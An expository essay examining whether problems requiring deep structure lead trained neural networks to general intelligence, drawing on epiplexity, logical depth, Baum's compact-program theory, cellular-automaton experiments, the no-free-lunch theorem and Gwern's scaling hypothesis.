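# Do Problems That Demand Deep Structure Make Trained Networks Generally Intelligent?

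## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A neural network is a large formula that a computer adjusts until its outputs match a set of examples. On some problems, a network can succeed by memorising individual cases or by using a shortcut, a surface pattern that gives right answers without reflecting what produced them. Other problems are too large and varied for either method. According to a long-standing argument, a network that does well on these problems must have found the regularities behind the data, and a network that has found them is generally intelligent.

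The argument makes three claims:

1. Some problems have no solution except through their deep structure, meaning a regularity that is compact compared with the data it explains, holds for cases not yet seen, and takes real computation to find or use.
2. A large network that trains long enough on such problems will find that structure.
3. A network that has found it is generally intelligent: roughly, able to handle a wide range of tasks that nobody prepared it for.

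Each of these claims can be false even if the others are true. An exam that looks demanding may repeat questions from the training data, in which case a good mark shows only memorization. An encrypted message may have a compact explanation, consisting of the plain text and a short key, that no feasible amount of training would uncover. A pocket calculator contains the rules of arithmetic but can do nothing else. The better-known scaling hypothesis, that bigger networks with more data keep gaining ability, could be true even if one of these claims were false.

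### A network that continues a sequence of digits

In the sequence 1 1 2 3 5 8 3 1 4 5 9 4 3 7 0 7, each digit after the first two is the last digit of the sum of the two before it, so 5 and 8 give 3. A learner sees only the digits and has to predict the next one.

Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes on the total, usually after replacing a negative total with zero. Units that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer, and the next layer takes their outputs as its inputs. Four units in two layers are enough for the digit rule. The three units in the first layer each add the two previous digits. The first passes on the sum, the second subtracts 9 before passing it on, and the third subtracts 10, with negative results replaced by zero. The unit in the second layer takes the first number, subtracts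 ten times the second, and adds ten times the third. For 5 and 8, the first layer gives 13, 4 and 3, and the output is 13 − 40 + 30 = 3. For 2 and 3, it gives 5, 0 and 0, and the output is 5.

Training sets the weights of a real network, and a still smaller example shows how. It has one unit with two weights, *a* and *b*, and doesn't drop tens. Given the digits *x* and *y*, the unit predicts *ax* + *by*. Both weights start at 0.5, and in the training example the digits 2 and 3 are followed by 5. The unit predicts 2.5. Training works by reducing the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction is. Here the loss is the squared error, 6.25. Gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, in proportion to how steeply the loss changes with that weight. The slope is 2 × (2.5 − 5) × 2 = −10 for *a* and −15 for *b*. With a step size of 0.01, the weights become 0.6 and 0.65,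 the prediction rises to 3.15, and the loss falls to 3.42.

Each further step removes 26% of the remaining error. With a step size above 1/13, every step would overshoot by more than the error it corrects, and the loss would grow. Boston University's course notes *Neural Networks I* give an example of the same behaviour with a single weight and the loss 3*w*² − 4*w* + 5, where step sizes above 1/3 increase the loss. In a network with many layers, a procedure called backpropagation calculates the slope for every weight by passing the error back from the output.

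Training on this one case ends near *a* = 0.88 and *b* = 1.08, which is close to the true rule but not exactly it. Infinitely many pairs of weights turn 2 and 3 into 5, including *a* = 2.5 and *b* = 0, which ignores the second digit. Gradient descent with small steps ends at the fitting pair nearest to the starting point, though the data support every fitting pair equally. A learner's tendency to arrive at some rules rather than others when several fit the data is called its inductive bias. If a second case is added, 3 and 5 followed by 8, only *a* = *b* = 1 fits both. Large networks generally have so many weights that many different settings fit all the training data, so what the network does on new cases depends on its inductive bias.

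The digit sequence also shows that right answers may be weak evidence that a learner is adding. There are only a hundred pairs of digits, so a table with a hundred entries can answer every question about the rule. A learner can also copy the digit from sixty places back, which is always right once it has seen sixty digits, because the sequence repeats after sixty places whatever two digits it starts from. If the sequence used twenty-digit numbers instead, and kept only the last twenty digits of each sum, the table would need 10⁴⁰ entries and the sequence started from 1, 1 would take 1.5 × 10²⁰ steps to repeat. The four-unit network, given exact arithmetic, would need only larger constants. The first claim is about problems of this larger kind.

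Predicting the next digit is a simple case of next-token prediction, the task language models are trained on. A token is a word or a piece of one. The network gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came. A network that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of 2.30 per digit. One that has learned only that the sequence runs odd, odd, even can rule out half the digits, which lowers its loss to 1.61. One that has learned the rule has a loss near zero. Learning part of the pattern therefore lowers the loss, which is part of why people such as Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, have hoped that prediction alone would lead a network to learn what lies behind the text. But copying the digit from sixty places back also gives a loss near zero, so the loss doesn't show whether a network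 is copying or adding.

After this first stage, called pre-training, developers usually add reinforcement learning, which trains the model on a score instead of the known next token. *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview by the podcaster Patel, describes the usual procedure. The model takes thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps to produce a solution, a grader scores it, and that one score becomes the training signal for every step. The model learns nothing until it has produced a solution. In the digit example, this would mean asking for the thousandth digit and replying only "right" or "wrong". That one reply would cover 998 additions, whereas ordinary prediction gives a correction at each digit, and a lucky guess would get the same score as a correct calculation. A value function, which estimates how well an attempt is going, can provide a signal sooner, just as a chess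 player who loses a piece can tell that something went wrong before the game ends.

Reinforcement learning comes after pre-training because that signal is so thin. In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy*, an interview from October 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Karpathy recalled an early attempt there to train agents to operate web pages by keyboard and mouse. The agents received rewards too rarely to learn anything. Today's computer-using agents start from a language model that already has useful internal representations. Reinforcement learning also depends more on human choice, because pre-training uses nearly all available text, while developers have to pick the tasks for reinforcement learning. Sutskever suspects that they often pick tasks that resemble the tests they want their models to pass. If so, a network may be trained on a narrower range of structure than one would infer from its test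 scores.

### Two senses of "deep"

"Deep" refers to the number of layers in a network when we speak of deep learning, but it describes the data when we speak of deep structure. Neither kind of depth implies the other. A network with a hundred layers can memorise its training data, and a program of a few lines, left running for a year, can produce data whose regularity is very hard to find.

Kolmogorov complexity is the usual starting point for making the second sense exact. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, *K*(*x*) = min{|*p*| : *U*(*p*) = *x*}, the length of the shortest program *p* that makes a fixed universal computer *U* output the string *x* and halt. Kolmogorov complexity measures compactness but not depth. A string of coin tosses has no structure to discover, yet its complexity is about the highest possible because nothing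 shorter than the string itself will reproduce it.

In *Complexity in the Universe*, the IBM researcher Bennett looked at running time instead. A short, fast program can produce a long row of zeros, and a long, fast one can produce a series of coin tosses by just printing them, so both are shallow. The second million digits of pi look as patternless as coin tosses, yet a short program produces them, and all the known short programs that do so are slow. Such a string may be deep, though Bennett notes that nobody has proved it. In the formal definition, *P*(*x*) is the chance that a computer fed a random program outputs *x*, and *P*ₜ(*x*) is the chance that it does so within *t* steps. The string is *t*-deep with *b* bits of confidence if *P*ₜ(*x*)/*P*(*x*) < 2⁻ᵇ. With *b* = 10, programs that finish within *t* steps account for less than a thousandth of the total chance of producing the string.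 By this standard, the digit sequence discussed earlier is compact but shallow, since a few short additions produce it.

Bennett's depth concerns the computation needed to run a rule once one has it, but for a trained network, finding the rule may be harder. In a later essay, *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett calls an object cryptic if finding a near-minimal program for it takes a great deal of computation. Finzi and colleagues build this limit into their measure, epiplexity, which is the amount of structural information that a learner with limited computation can extract from data. The output of a strong pseudorandom generator comes from a short program, but no learner with feasible computing power can distinguish it from noise without the generator's secret seed. So the claim that training finds deep structure can hold, at best, only for compact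 rules that leave some trace in the data that a learner can use to find them.

Networks seem to be biased towards compact patterns. Goldblum reports in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that GPT-3 generates low-complexity sequences with exponentially higher probability than complex ones, and that even untrained GPT models with random weights have some of this bias. This supports the second claim only up to a point, because "copy from sixty places back" is also a low-complexity rule.

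### Baum's compact program

In *What is Thought?*, the physicist and computer scientist Eric Baum (2004) developed an early version of the idea into a theory of the mind. He argues that meaning is the computational exploitation of the world's compact underlying structure, and that mind is the execution of an evolved program that exploits this structure. The program can be compact only because it reuses code. Its modules capture real concepts, and a module that evolved for one purpose can serve others metaphorically.

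The theory rests on a formal version of Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler explanations are preferable. There are at most 2ⁿ programs of *n* bits. A program that errs on a fraction *ε* of cases fits *m* randomly drawn examples perfectly with probability at most (1 − *ε*)ᵐ, so the chance that any such program does so is at most 2ⁿ(1 − *ε*)ᵐ. For 100-bit programs, a 1% error rate and 10,000 examples, that is about 3 in 10¹⁴. A short program that fits a lot of data is therefore very unlikely to fit by luck. The proof covers only new cases drawn from the same source as the old ones, and it assumes that somebody has already found the program. Baum calls it a conjecture that such a program will also behave sensibly in the world at large.

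In a 2004 review of *What Is Thought?*, Laakso objected that WinZip compresses files and nobody thinks it understands them, and asked why a "SuperWinZip" that compressed more things better would be any different. This is a good objection to compression alone. Programs like WinZip work largely by replacing repeated stretches with pointers to earlier copies. Given a million of the digits above, one would store roughly the first sixty and then point backwards, without doing any addition. Baum has a partial answer, because the theory requires a program to act effectively as well as be small, and a pointer to an old copy doesn't help with a sequence that has not yet repeated. But Laakso is right that the book leaves open how much compression it takes before only the real rule will do.

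Baum places the compact program in the DNA. The genome is the source code and the brain is the executable. On this view, learning within a lifetime is fast because the genes have already narrowed it to things that matter. For example, Baum thinks a child learning language mostly attaches labels to modules that the genes have biased the brain to build.

Evolution did most of the computation that produced human intelligence, and Baum tried to estimate how much. Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes his figures: a DNA program of about 80 million bits, and about 10³⁵ creatures in the lineage of trials that led to humans. Testing every program in order of length would have used up that many trials by the time the programs were little more than 100 bits long. A search that found the best *n*-bit program after about *n*⁴ attempts would need about 10³² attempts for 80 million bits, which is fewer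 than evolution had. Palermo points out that evolution has no fixed data set to reproduce and no clear notion of a best organism, so these numbers are little more than an aid to intuition. Baum (2008), in *Project to Build Programs that Understand*, gives a different estimate of 10⁴⁴ creatures, a billion times as many. With either figure, blind search fails and an individual life contributes very little of the total computation.

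This matters for the claim that a large network will find deep structure if it trains long enough. Humans are the obvious example of a generally intelligent learner, and if Baum is right, their intelligence came from evolution plus a short period of learning. A network normally starts from random weights, so training would have to do the work of both. Baum thought it couldn't. The 2008 paper calls simulating evolution hopeless, and warns that a learner that can add knowledge too easily, without enough constraint, will memorise its examples and fail on new problems. The book also argues that backpropagation by itself can never improve the way a network learns, whereas evolution improved how learning happens when it produced sex and language.

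Some of this now looks wrong. Karpathy, who calls pre-training a "crappy evolution", told Patel that predicting internet text gives a network both knowledge and small internal algorithms, including those for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new pattern from its input while its weights stay fixed. So gradient descent did produce a second way of learning, and it produced fluent language in networks that began without evolved modules. But this took a vast amount of data. By Patel's figures, Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens. Sutskever remarks that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of such data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply.

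It isn't settled whether evolution explains that difference. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the gap between the complexity of the brain's wiring and the size of the genome at six orders of magnitude or more, so the genome can't be a list of connections. It could hold Baum's compact modules or mainly a good learning procedure, and the gap is consistent with both. Artificial versions of the bottleneck show at least that an inherited starting point can help. According to *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), methods that generate a network's initial structure from something more compact have matched or beaten conventional oversized networks trained from scratch.

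Sutskever favours the learning procedure. He told Patel that evolution may well have given people a great deal for vision and movement, but that mathematics and programming are far too recent for that. People still learn them well, which suggests to him that humans have better machine learning. Baum could reply that people reuse old modules for space and cause when they learn new subjects, and it is hard to see what evidence about people would decide between the two views. If Sutskever is right, a better training method might close the gap between networks and people without anything like evolution's search. On Baum's view, a network has to make up for that search somehow, and the fact that people learn fast gives little reason to expect that it will.

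The three claims can be restated as questions about networks. Which problems can't be solved by memorizing a table of answers or copying an earlier part of the data? When a problem can only be solved by learning its structure, does gradient descent from random weights find that structure, and what does it find otherwise? If a network has learned the rule behind one kind of data, how much else can it do?

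## Which problems cannot be solved without finding their structure

A table of all the products of two ten-digit numbers needs about 10²⁰ rows. At nine bytes a row, it would fill 900 million one-terabyte disks. A program that multiplies by the school method fits in a few hundred bytes. A learner trained on a billion examples has seen only one in every hundred billion pairs, so almost every question in a fair test will be new to it, so memorising won't help.

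As with the digit sequence, memorising works for small multiplication problems. The school method itself relies on memorising the hundred products of single digits. How far memorising can go depends on the learner's memory. A learner with ten gigabytes could store every product of two four-digit numbers, which takes about a third of a gigabyte, but not every product of two five-digit numbers, which takes more than 40.

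Whether a learner must find a problem's structure also depends on the test. If the test asks only for the last digit of each product, the hundred-row table of single-digit products is enough, because the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. If the test accepts answers within about 10%, a learner can count the digits and look up the first two of each number in a table of 8,100 rows. Either test could use ten-digit numbers without requiring the learner to multiply them. So a claim that a problem cannot be solved without finding its structure applies only to a given problem size, amount of memory, and set of test cases.

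Even then, counting rules out only the table. It doesn't show that the learner uses the school method, since there are other ways to multiply. What does follow can be made exact, because anything that predicts data well can also compress it. For *n* questions *X* with answers *Y*, Goldblum derives the bound

*K*(*Y*|*X*)/*n* ≤ CE/ln 2 + (*K*(*p*) + 2 log₂ *K*(*p*) + *c*)/*n*.

Here *K*(*Y*|*X*) is the length of the shortest program that turns the questions into the answers, CE is the predictor's average loss, *K*(*p*) is the length of the shortest description of the predictor, and *c* is a small constant. When there are far more answers than the predictor could store, a low loss is possible only if the answers have a short description. Suppose a trillion yes-or-no answers come from coin tosses and the predictor fits in a billion bits. Giving both answers equal probability yields a loss of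 0.693, and the predictor will almost certainly improve on that by no more than 0.0007. A network that does much better than chance on that many cases has found some compact regularity. The bound doesn't determine which one, and it could be a rule for copying a digit from sixty places back.

### Four kinds of problem

Elementary cellular automata provide a convenient set of examples, because very similar programs produce very different problems. Each automaton is a row of cells that hold 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible neighbourhoods, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to read a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. With these and a few other examples, problems fall into four kinds:

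- Sometimes a shortcut is enough. Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps the reversals have cancelled out and the whole row has moved 48 places to the right, so a learner can copy the answer without running the rule. The loss fell almost at once. Predicting where a planet will be next month is similar, since one can extend its past orbit without knowing the law of gravitation.
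- Sometimes the problem requires structure and a learner can find it. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide. There are far too many possible rows for a table, but the loss kept falling slowly as training went on.
- Sometimes there is structure that no feasible learner can find, as in the output of a strong pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short secret seed into a long string. Cryptographers believe that such generators exist but haven't proved it. (Weaker generators, like those in ordinary software, are another matter.)
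- Sometimes there is no structure. Nobody can predict fair coin tosses better than chance, however long they train.

The loss curve stays flat for both of the last two kinds, so a failed training run is poor evidence that the data have no structure.

Whether a transformer finds the structure can also depend on the number of steps and the direction of the task. Rule 30 sets each cell to 1 if either its left neighbour is 1 or at least one of the other two cells (itself and its right neighbour) is 1, but not both. The transformers in the experiment made no progress on 48 steps of Rule 30, but a transformer reached the lowest possible loss on eight. When the task was to work backwards from the result to the starting row, the loss stayed above the minimum even with eight steps.

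The failure at 48 steps may come from the difficulty of running the rule rather than finding it. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can predict its outcome faster than simulating every step, even when its law is known. Rule 15 is reducible, since jumping ahead by 48 million steps is as easy as jumping ahead by 48. Rule 30 is Wolfram's standard candidate for an irreducible process. Bennett's related idea of logical depth applies to a finished string and measures how long the near-shortest programs take to produce it. Irreducibility is a stronger obstacle to prediction, because even a longer program couldn't reach the outcome faster. A network that has found the law of an irreducible process will still fail if it can't carry out enough steps.

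### Regularities that appear only after recoding

Structure may also be hard to find because it lies in a relation between inputs. Clark and Thornton (1993), in *Trading Spaces*, give an example with two inputs, one output and six cases:

| First input | Second input | Output | Difference between inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
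| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first input alone doesn't help predict the output, which is 1 half the time whatever that input's value. The second helps a little: when it is 2, the output is 1 in two cases out of three. But the output is 1 exactly when the difference between the inputs is 1. Clark and Thornton call a regularity type-1 if it shows up as a frequency in the data as given, and type-2 if it shows up only after some recoding, such as taking the difference. A learner can check all the type-1 frequencies fairly quickly, but the possible recodings are endless, since any program could be one.

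Parity is the problem of deciding whether a row of bits contains an odd number of 1s, and it is purely type-2. Across the 16 possible four-bit inputs, fixing any three bits leaves the output equally likely to be 0 or 1. Clark and Thornton trained networks with many different internal layouts on 12 of the 16 cases. The error on those 12 usually fell to zero within a thousand passes through the data, but performance on the other four never got much better than chance.

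But the counting argument implies that this test didn't require finding structure. A network can easily store twelve rows, after which training has no error left to reduce. The result shows that networks can easily miss a type-2 regularity, not that they can't find one. With 100 bits, the full table would have about 10³⁰ rows, and storing a sample of them wouldn't help with new cases.

Memory can matter even when the learner isn't storing a table. Suppose the output is the parity of an unknown subset of *n* bits. A learner that can keep somewhat more than *n* examples can find the subset by solving linear equations, which takes about *n*² bits of memory. Finzi and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by the computer scientist Ran Raz that a learner with substantially less memory than that needs exponentially many random examples to find the same short rule.

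Clark and Thornton think learners have to reach type-2 regularities in stages. One of their problems lists the numbers and suits of the cards in two poker hands and asks whether the first hand wins. Any single card gives almost no clue to the answer. Suppose a learner can only subtract two values and test values for equality. It can build a detector for straights by subtracting neighbouring cards in a sorted hand, and a detector for two pairs by using equality tests. It can then combine the detectors to recognise cases where the first hand wins with a straight against two pairs. At this last stage, the regularity has become type-1.

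It is less clear whether learning has to go this way. Clark and Thornton's argument is convincing for a learner that tries recodings blindly, but gradient descent can move gradually towards a useful recoding if a partial version already lowers the loss. They acknowledge that backpropagation sometimes builds an internal recoding for problems like parity, but think it works only when the network's layout can express the recoding and gradient descent can reach it. That seems right, but it leaves open how many problems meet those conditions.

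### Separating structure from noise

It would help to measure how much structure a learner can get out of some data. Kolmogorov complexity is the wrong measure because it can be as high for coin tosses as for a compressed body of highly organised knowledge, and it is low for a pseudorandom string, from which a learner gets no structure.

An older measure, sophistication, deals with the first problem. It counts only the bits needed to describe a set of strings in which the given string is typical. For coin tosses the set is "all strings of this length", so sophistication is close to zero. But nobody can prove that any particular string's sophistication exceeds a certain constant, often no more than a few thousand bits. Sophistication also puts no limit on computing time, so it counts a pseudorandom string's short generator as structure instead of treating the string as noise.

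Epiplexity adds the time limit. Let *X* be the data, and consider every program *P* that can assign probabilities to possible data within time *T*. Finzi and colleagues choose the program *P*\* with the smallest total description length,

|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)],

where |*P*| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data once one has the program. The length of *P*\* is the epiplexity, *S*ₜ(*X*), and the remaining term is the time-bounded entropy, *H*ₜ(*X*). So the first number measures structure and the second measures whatever still looks random to a learner with that much time.

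A million coin tosses have about a million bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity. The string 010101… has very little of either. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any learner limited to polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*), *n* bits from a strong pseudorandom generator have nearly *n* bits of entropy and nearly constant epiplexity, as coin tosses do. A learner with unlimited time could try every seed, which would reduce the entropy to the length of the seed.

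The theory is weaker for data with a lot of structure. Finzi and colleagues prove, on a standard cryptographic assumption, that there are data whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. Logarithmic growth is very slow, and the proof doesn't produce an example of such data. The evidence that ordinary data contain a lot of structure comes from measurement.

Nobody can search every program, so the measurements use neural networks. The simpler method takes the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. Write *Pᵢ* for the network just before it trains on token *Zᵢ*, and *P*ₘ for the network after all *M* tokens. The estimate is the sum, over all the tokens, of

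log₂ 1/*Pᵢ*(*Zᵢ*) − log₂ 1/*P*ₘ(*Zᵢ*).

If the loss falls in a straight line from 3 bits per token to 1 bit over a million tokens, the area between the loss curve and its final value is a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. On coin tosses the curve is flat, so the area is zero. On 010101… the loss drops to almost zero after a few tokens, so the area is also very small.

This estimate isn't rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another and doesn't guarantee that a program of the estimated length would run within the time limit. A stricter method trains a second network on samples from the first and adds up how far their predictions differ during training. It takes two to ten times as long. The simpler estimates are usually several times larger, but the two methods rank data sets similarly, so comparisons between data sets are more reliable than absolute figures.

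Among the cellular automata, rule 54 had high epiplexity and moderate entropy, rule 30 had high entropy and almost no epiplexity, and rule 15 had little of either. In another experiment, a network was shown a starting row with up to five cells hidden and had to predict the row four steps later under rule 30. The loss reached its theoretical minimum, but the computation required grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as one would expect if the network was in effect trying every possibility for them. Epiplexity also rose. The program that generated the data only had to run the rule and delete a few cells, but the network also had to learn to infer the missing cells, so predicting data can require more structure than generating it.

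Finzi and colleagues use the same idea to explain AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes and AlphaZero used no human games, yet its network has tens of millions of weights. A short program could in principle play perfectly by searching every line to the end, but no computer could finish the search. A player with limited time instead needs knowledge of openings, piece values and tactics, which takes up space. Finzi and colleagues argue that the computation in self-play created this structure, but they don't measure it.

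Conway's Game of Life is another such case. On a two-dimensional grid, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Someone with enough computing power can run these rules, but someone with less can do better by learning to recognise the blocks, oscillators and travelling "gliders" that appear and to predict what happens when they collide, even though a catalogue of these is much longer than the rules.

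Finzi and colleagues haven't proved this for the Game of Life, but they tested the idea on rule 54, with 64 steps. Some networks predicted the final row directly. Their epiplexity rose at first as they were given more computation, probably because they were learning more of the travelling patterns. Other networks wrote out every fourth row before the final one. With little computation, these did worse than the networks that predicted directly, but above a threshold they suddenly did better, and the best description of the data became abruptly shorter. They had likely switched to the exact rule.

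This complicates the claim that some problems can be solved only by finding their structure. A problem may have several levels of structure, and a learner that lacks the resources to learn the exact law may do well with a large collection of approximate patterns. Both the law and the patterns work better than a lookup table, and test scores alone may not show which of the two a network has learned.

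### Whether more structure helps on new tasks

A network that has absorbed more structure might be able to reuse it on cases that differ in kind from its training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution generalisation. That would connect epiplexity to general ability. Finzi and colleagues tested this idea by training networks on chess games written with either the moves or the final board first. The final board follows directly from the moves, but recovering the moves from it is harder, and the board-first version had higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples of each new task, the two networks were about equally good at chess puzzles, but the board-first network was clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

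They also found in small experiments that web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable. At larger scale, they estimated epiplexity from published scaling laws, which are formulas for how loss falls with more data and bigger models. With unlimited computation, their formula gives roughly 90 billion bits of structure for a trillion tokens of text, about 3% of the text's total information. It gives 5 billion bits for the same number of tokens from raw 32 × 32 images. This fits the common observation that training on text carries over to more tasks than training on images. But they didn't measure that carry-over in this comparison, and text differs from images in many other ways.

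Some of the same researchers tested the link in a follow-up, *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026), which describes it as largely untested until then. They trained a separate small model on each of five kinds of text: scientific preprints, computer code, web pages, biomedical papers and Wikipedia. Epiplexity correlated with average accuracy on seven language tests (*r* = 0.88, *p* = 0.05). Five data points are very few, and a model might do well simply because its training text resembles the tests.

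Selecting training text for its epiplexity is a better test, and it produced only small gains. A model with 1.3 billion weights averaged 43.3% on ten tests, against 42.8% with the best earlier selection method and 42.2% with no selection. At a tenth of that size, selecting for epiplexity and the earlier method were practically tied. Su and colleagues also trained a model to write high-epiplexity text for a second model. This raised the second model's average score on a set of language tasks from 73.9 to 76.7, but text from an untrained copy of the writer raised it to 76.0. So there is some evidence that structure in general is useful, but not that the amount of structure strongly predicts what a network will be able to do. Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is relevant to a given task.

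### The no-free-lunch theorem

All of this assumes that seen cases are some guide to unseen ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate what happens without that assumption. In their example, a learner guesses each morning for three days whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only whether it was tasty on earlier days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible learning methods, because a method specifies a guess for each of seven possible pasts. Every method makes no wrong guesses in one history, one in three histories, two in three, and three in one. If all the histories are equally likely, every method is wrong half the time on average, including one that always bets against the pattern so far.

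The general No Free Lunch theorem dates from the 1990s. Wolpert (2020) restates it in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* All learning algorithms perform equally well on cases outside the training data when their performance is averaged equally over every possible target function. On yes-or-no questions, they are all wrong half the time on average. If this average described the real world, there would be no reason to hope that one kind of network could learn many different things.

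The usual reply is that the world isn't a random draw from all possible functions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that weighting all functions equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because every unseen answer then stays at fifty-fifty whatever the learner has observed. Real data are much more compressible than a random draw would be. Fewer than one string in 500,000 can be shortened by even 20 bits, but Goldblum used trained networks to compress the labels of many real data sets far more than that.

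Wolpert doesn't claim that the world is uniform either, but objects that researchers can't choose an algorithm just from knowing that it isn't. They normally choose the method that does best on held-out data. Over all possible functions, choosing the method that does worst would succeed just as often, so preferring the best already assumes something about which functions are likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a version of this argument, in which any fixed procedure that makes predictions from data alone needs an inductive bias and will fail in some situations where another procedure would succeed.

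Goldblum found some evidence that the bias of neural networks suits the problems people care about. The evidence comes from turning tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, into images and training vision networks on them. Although the tables had no spatial structure for such networks to exploit, the trained networks were compressible enough to guarantee most of their accuracy on new cases. This suggests that the networks have a general bias toward simple rules, not just one that suits images.

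## Why accurate prediction or competent action should require structure

There are too many pairs of ten-digit numbers for any table to hold their products. But ordinary text mixes gossip, recipes, court reports and physics, and nobody can say in advance how much of it a learner could handle with shortcuts. The case that language models have to find structure therefore rests on a more general argument about what very accurate prediction would require. Researchers have turned a related argument, about agents that can reach many different goals, into theorems.

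### Loss as the length of a message

Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical copies of a model, and the sender wants to transmit a text in as few bits as possible. If the model gives four possible next words the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, they can use the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111. A word with probability *p* then takes log₂ 1/*p* bits, which is one bit for the most likely word and three for each of the two least likely. The receiver decodes the word, feeds it to the second copy of the model, and gets the same probabilities for the next word as the sender. When the probabilities aren't powers of 1/2, arithmetic coding can encode the whole text to within about two bits of the total this formula gives.

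The log₂ 1/*p* bits used to encode a word are also the model's loss on that word, calculated with base-2 instead of natural logarithms. (The loss of 2.30 for guessing evenly among ten digits is 3.32 bits.) So the total loss on a text is the length of the compressed message, and any regularity that the model misses makes the message longer.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay from 2020, the writer Gwern describes what a model learns as the message gets shorter. The figures are rough:

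| Loss in bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: every possible byte is equally likely |
| About 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, and how punctuation and plurals work |
| Just under 3 | Which words go together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| About 2 | Enough grammar for sentences that make some sense |
| 1 to 2 | Enough to sound human for a few sentences |
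| About 0.7 | As much as a human reader, by Gwern's estimate |

People rely on logic, on cause and effect, and on their knowledge of what other people want, and these leave traces in what they write. A model learns the easy statistical patterns first. After that, it can lower its loss much further only by learning the harder reasoning and knowledge behind those traces. Gwern calls this conclusion the pretraining thesis.

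The strong form of the scaling hypothesis adds that once researchers have an architecture they can enlarge, such as the transformer, they need only train ever larger networks on ever more data for sophisticated behaviour to emerge. On this view, it emerges because it is the easiest way to do well on so many tasks at once. Gwern attributes a weak form to DeepMind, in which intelligence needs very large components but researchers still have to invent the right algorithm for each of them. The pretraining thesis concerns only what a very low loss would require, so it could be true even if both forms of the scaling hypothesis were false.

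### What the last bits contain

As patterns get more interesting, learning them reduces a model's prediction loss by less. Gwern's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that hasn't learned how names relate to gender, and gives "he" and "she" equal probability, has a loss of one bit on the pronoun. Learning the connection reduces that loss to almost zero. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, the difference is about 0.014 bits per character. Any English speaker would notice the wrong pronoun immediately, yet getting it right reduces the loss by only about a two-hundredth as much as learning how often each letter occurs.

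Rarer mistakes raise the average loss even less. Suppose that once in 50,000 characters a model fails to account for an earlier death in a novel, and gives the right word a probability of 1/16. This mistake adds four bits to the total loss, or 0.00008 bits per character.

Gwern sums this up as "the last bits are deepest", and compares it to differences between people. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug or walk downstairs. People differ more in how they handle rare and unfamiliar decisions, and one bad decision among millions can send somebody to prison. A tiny improvement in the average may therefore matter a lot if it comes from handling such decisions better.

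This would explain why a modest fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, GPT-3 halved the loss of its predecessor, GPT-2, but the essay compares a figure in bits with one in natural-log units. In the same unit, the loss fell by only about a quarter. That fall came with the ability to learn many new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, so the corrected figure fits Gwern's point better than the original.

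But not all of the last bits reflect deep structure. Some reflect choices that nobody could predict, such as which of two equally good adjectives a writer used. Others reflect obscure facts. Memorising a surname saves as many bits as working out an equally improbable word by reasoning, and a large body of text contains many surnames. So the loss can keep falling for a long time without the network learning to reason any better.

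### From the text to its causes

Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. What people write depends on their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a good enough predictor would have to work these out. Patel asked whether a model that learns to predict people could ever surpass them. Sutskever answered that one could ask it what a person of great insight would do, and that it might be able to extrapolate the answer from ordinary people even if no such person exists. He gave no evidence that networks can extrapolate that far. In their November 2025 interview, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

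Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a more concrete example in *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an interview somewhere on the internet, a student asks a physics professor a question, and the professor thinks in silence before answering. To predict the answer accurately, a model has to predict how the professor will understand the question, what the professor knows, and how the professor will apply that knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if the model can predict an answer that has never appeared anywhere before, it must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

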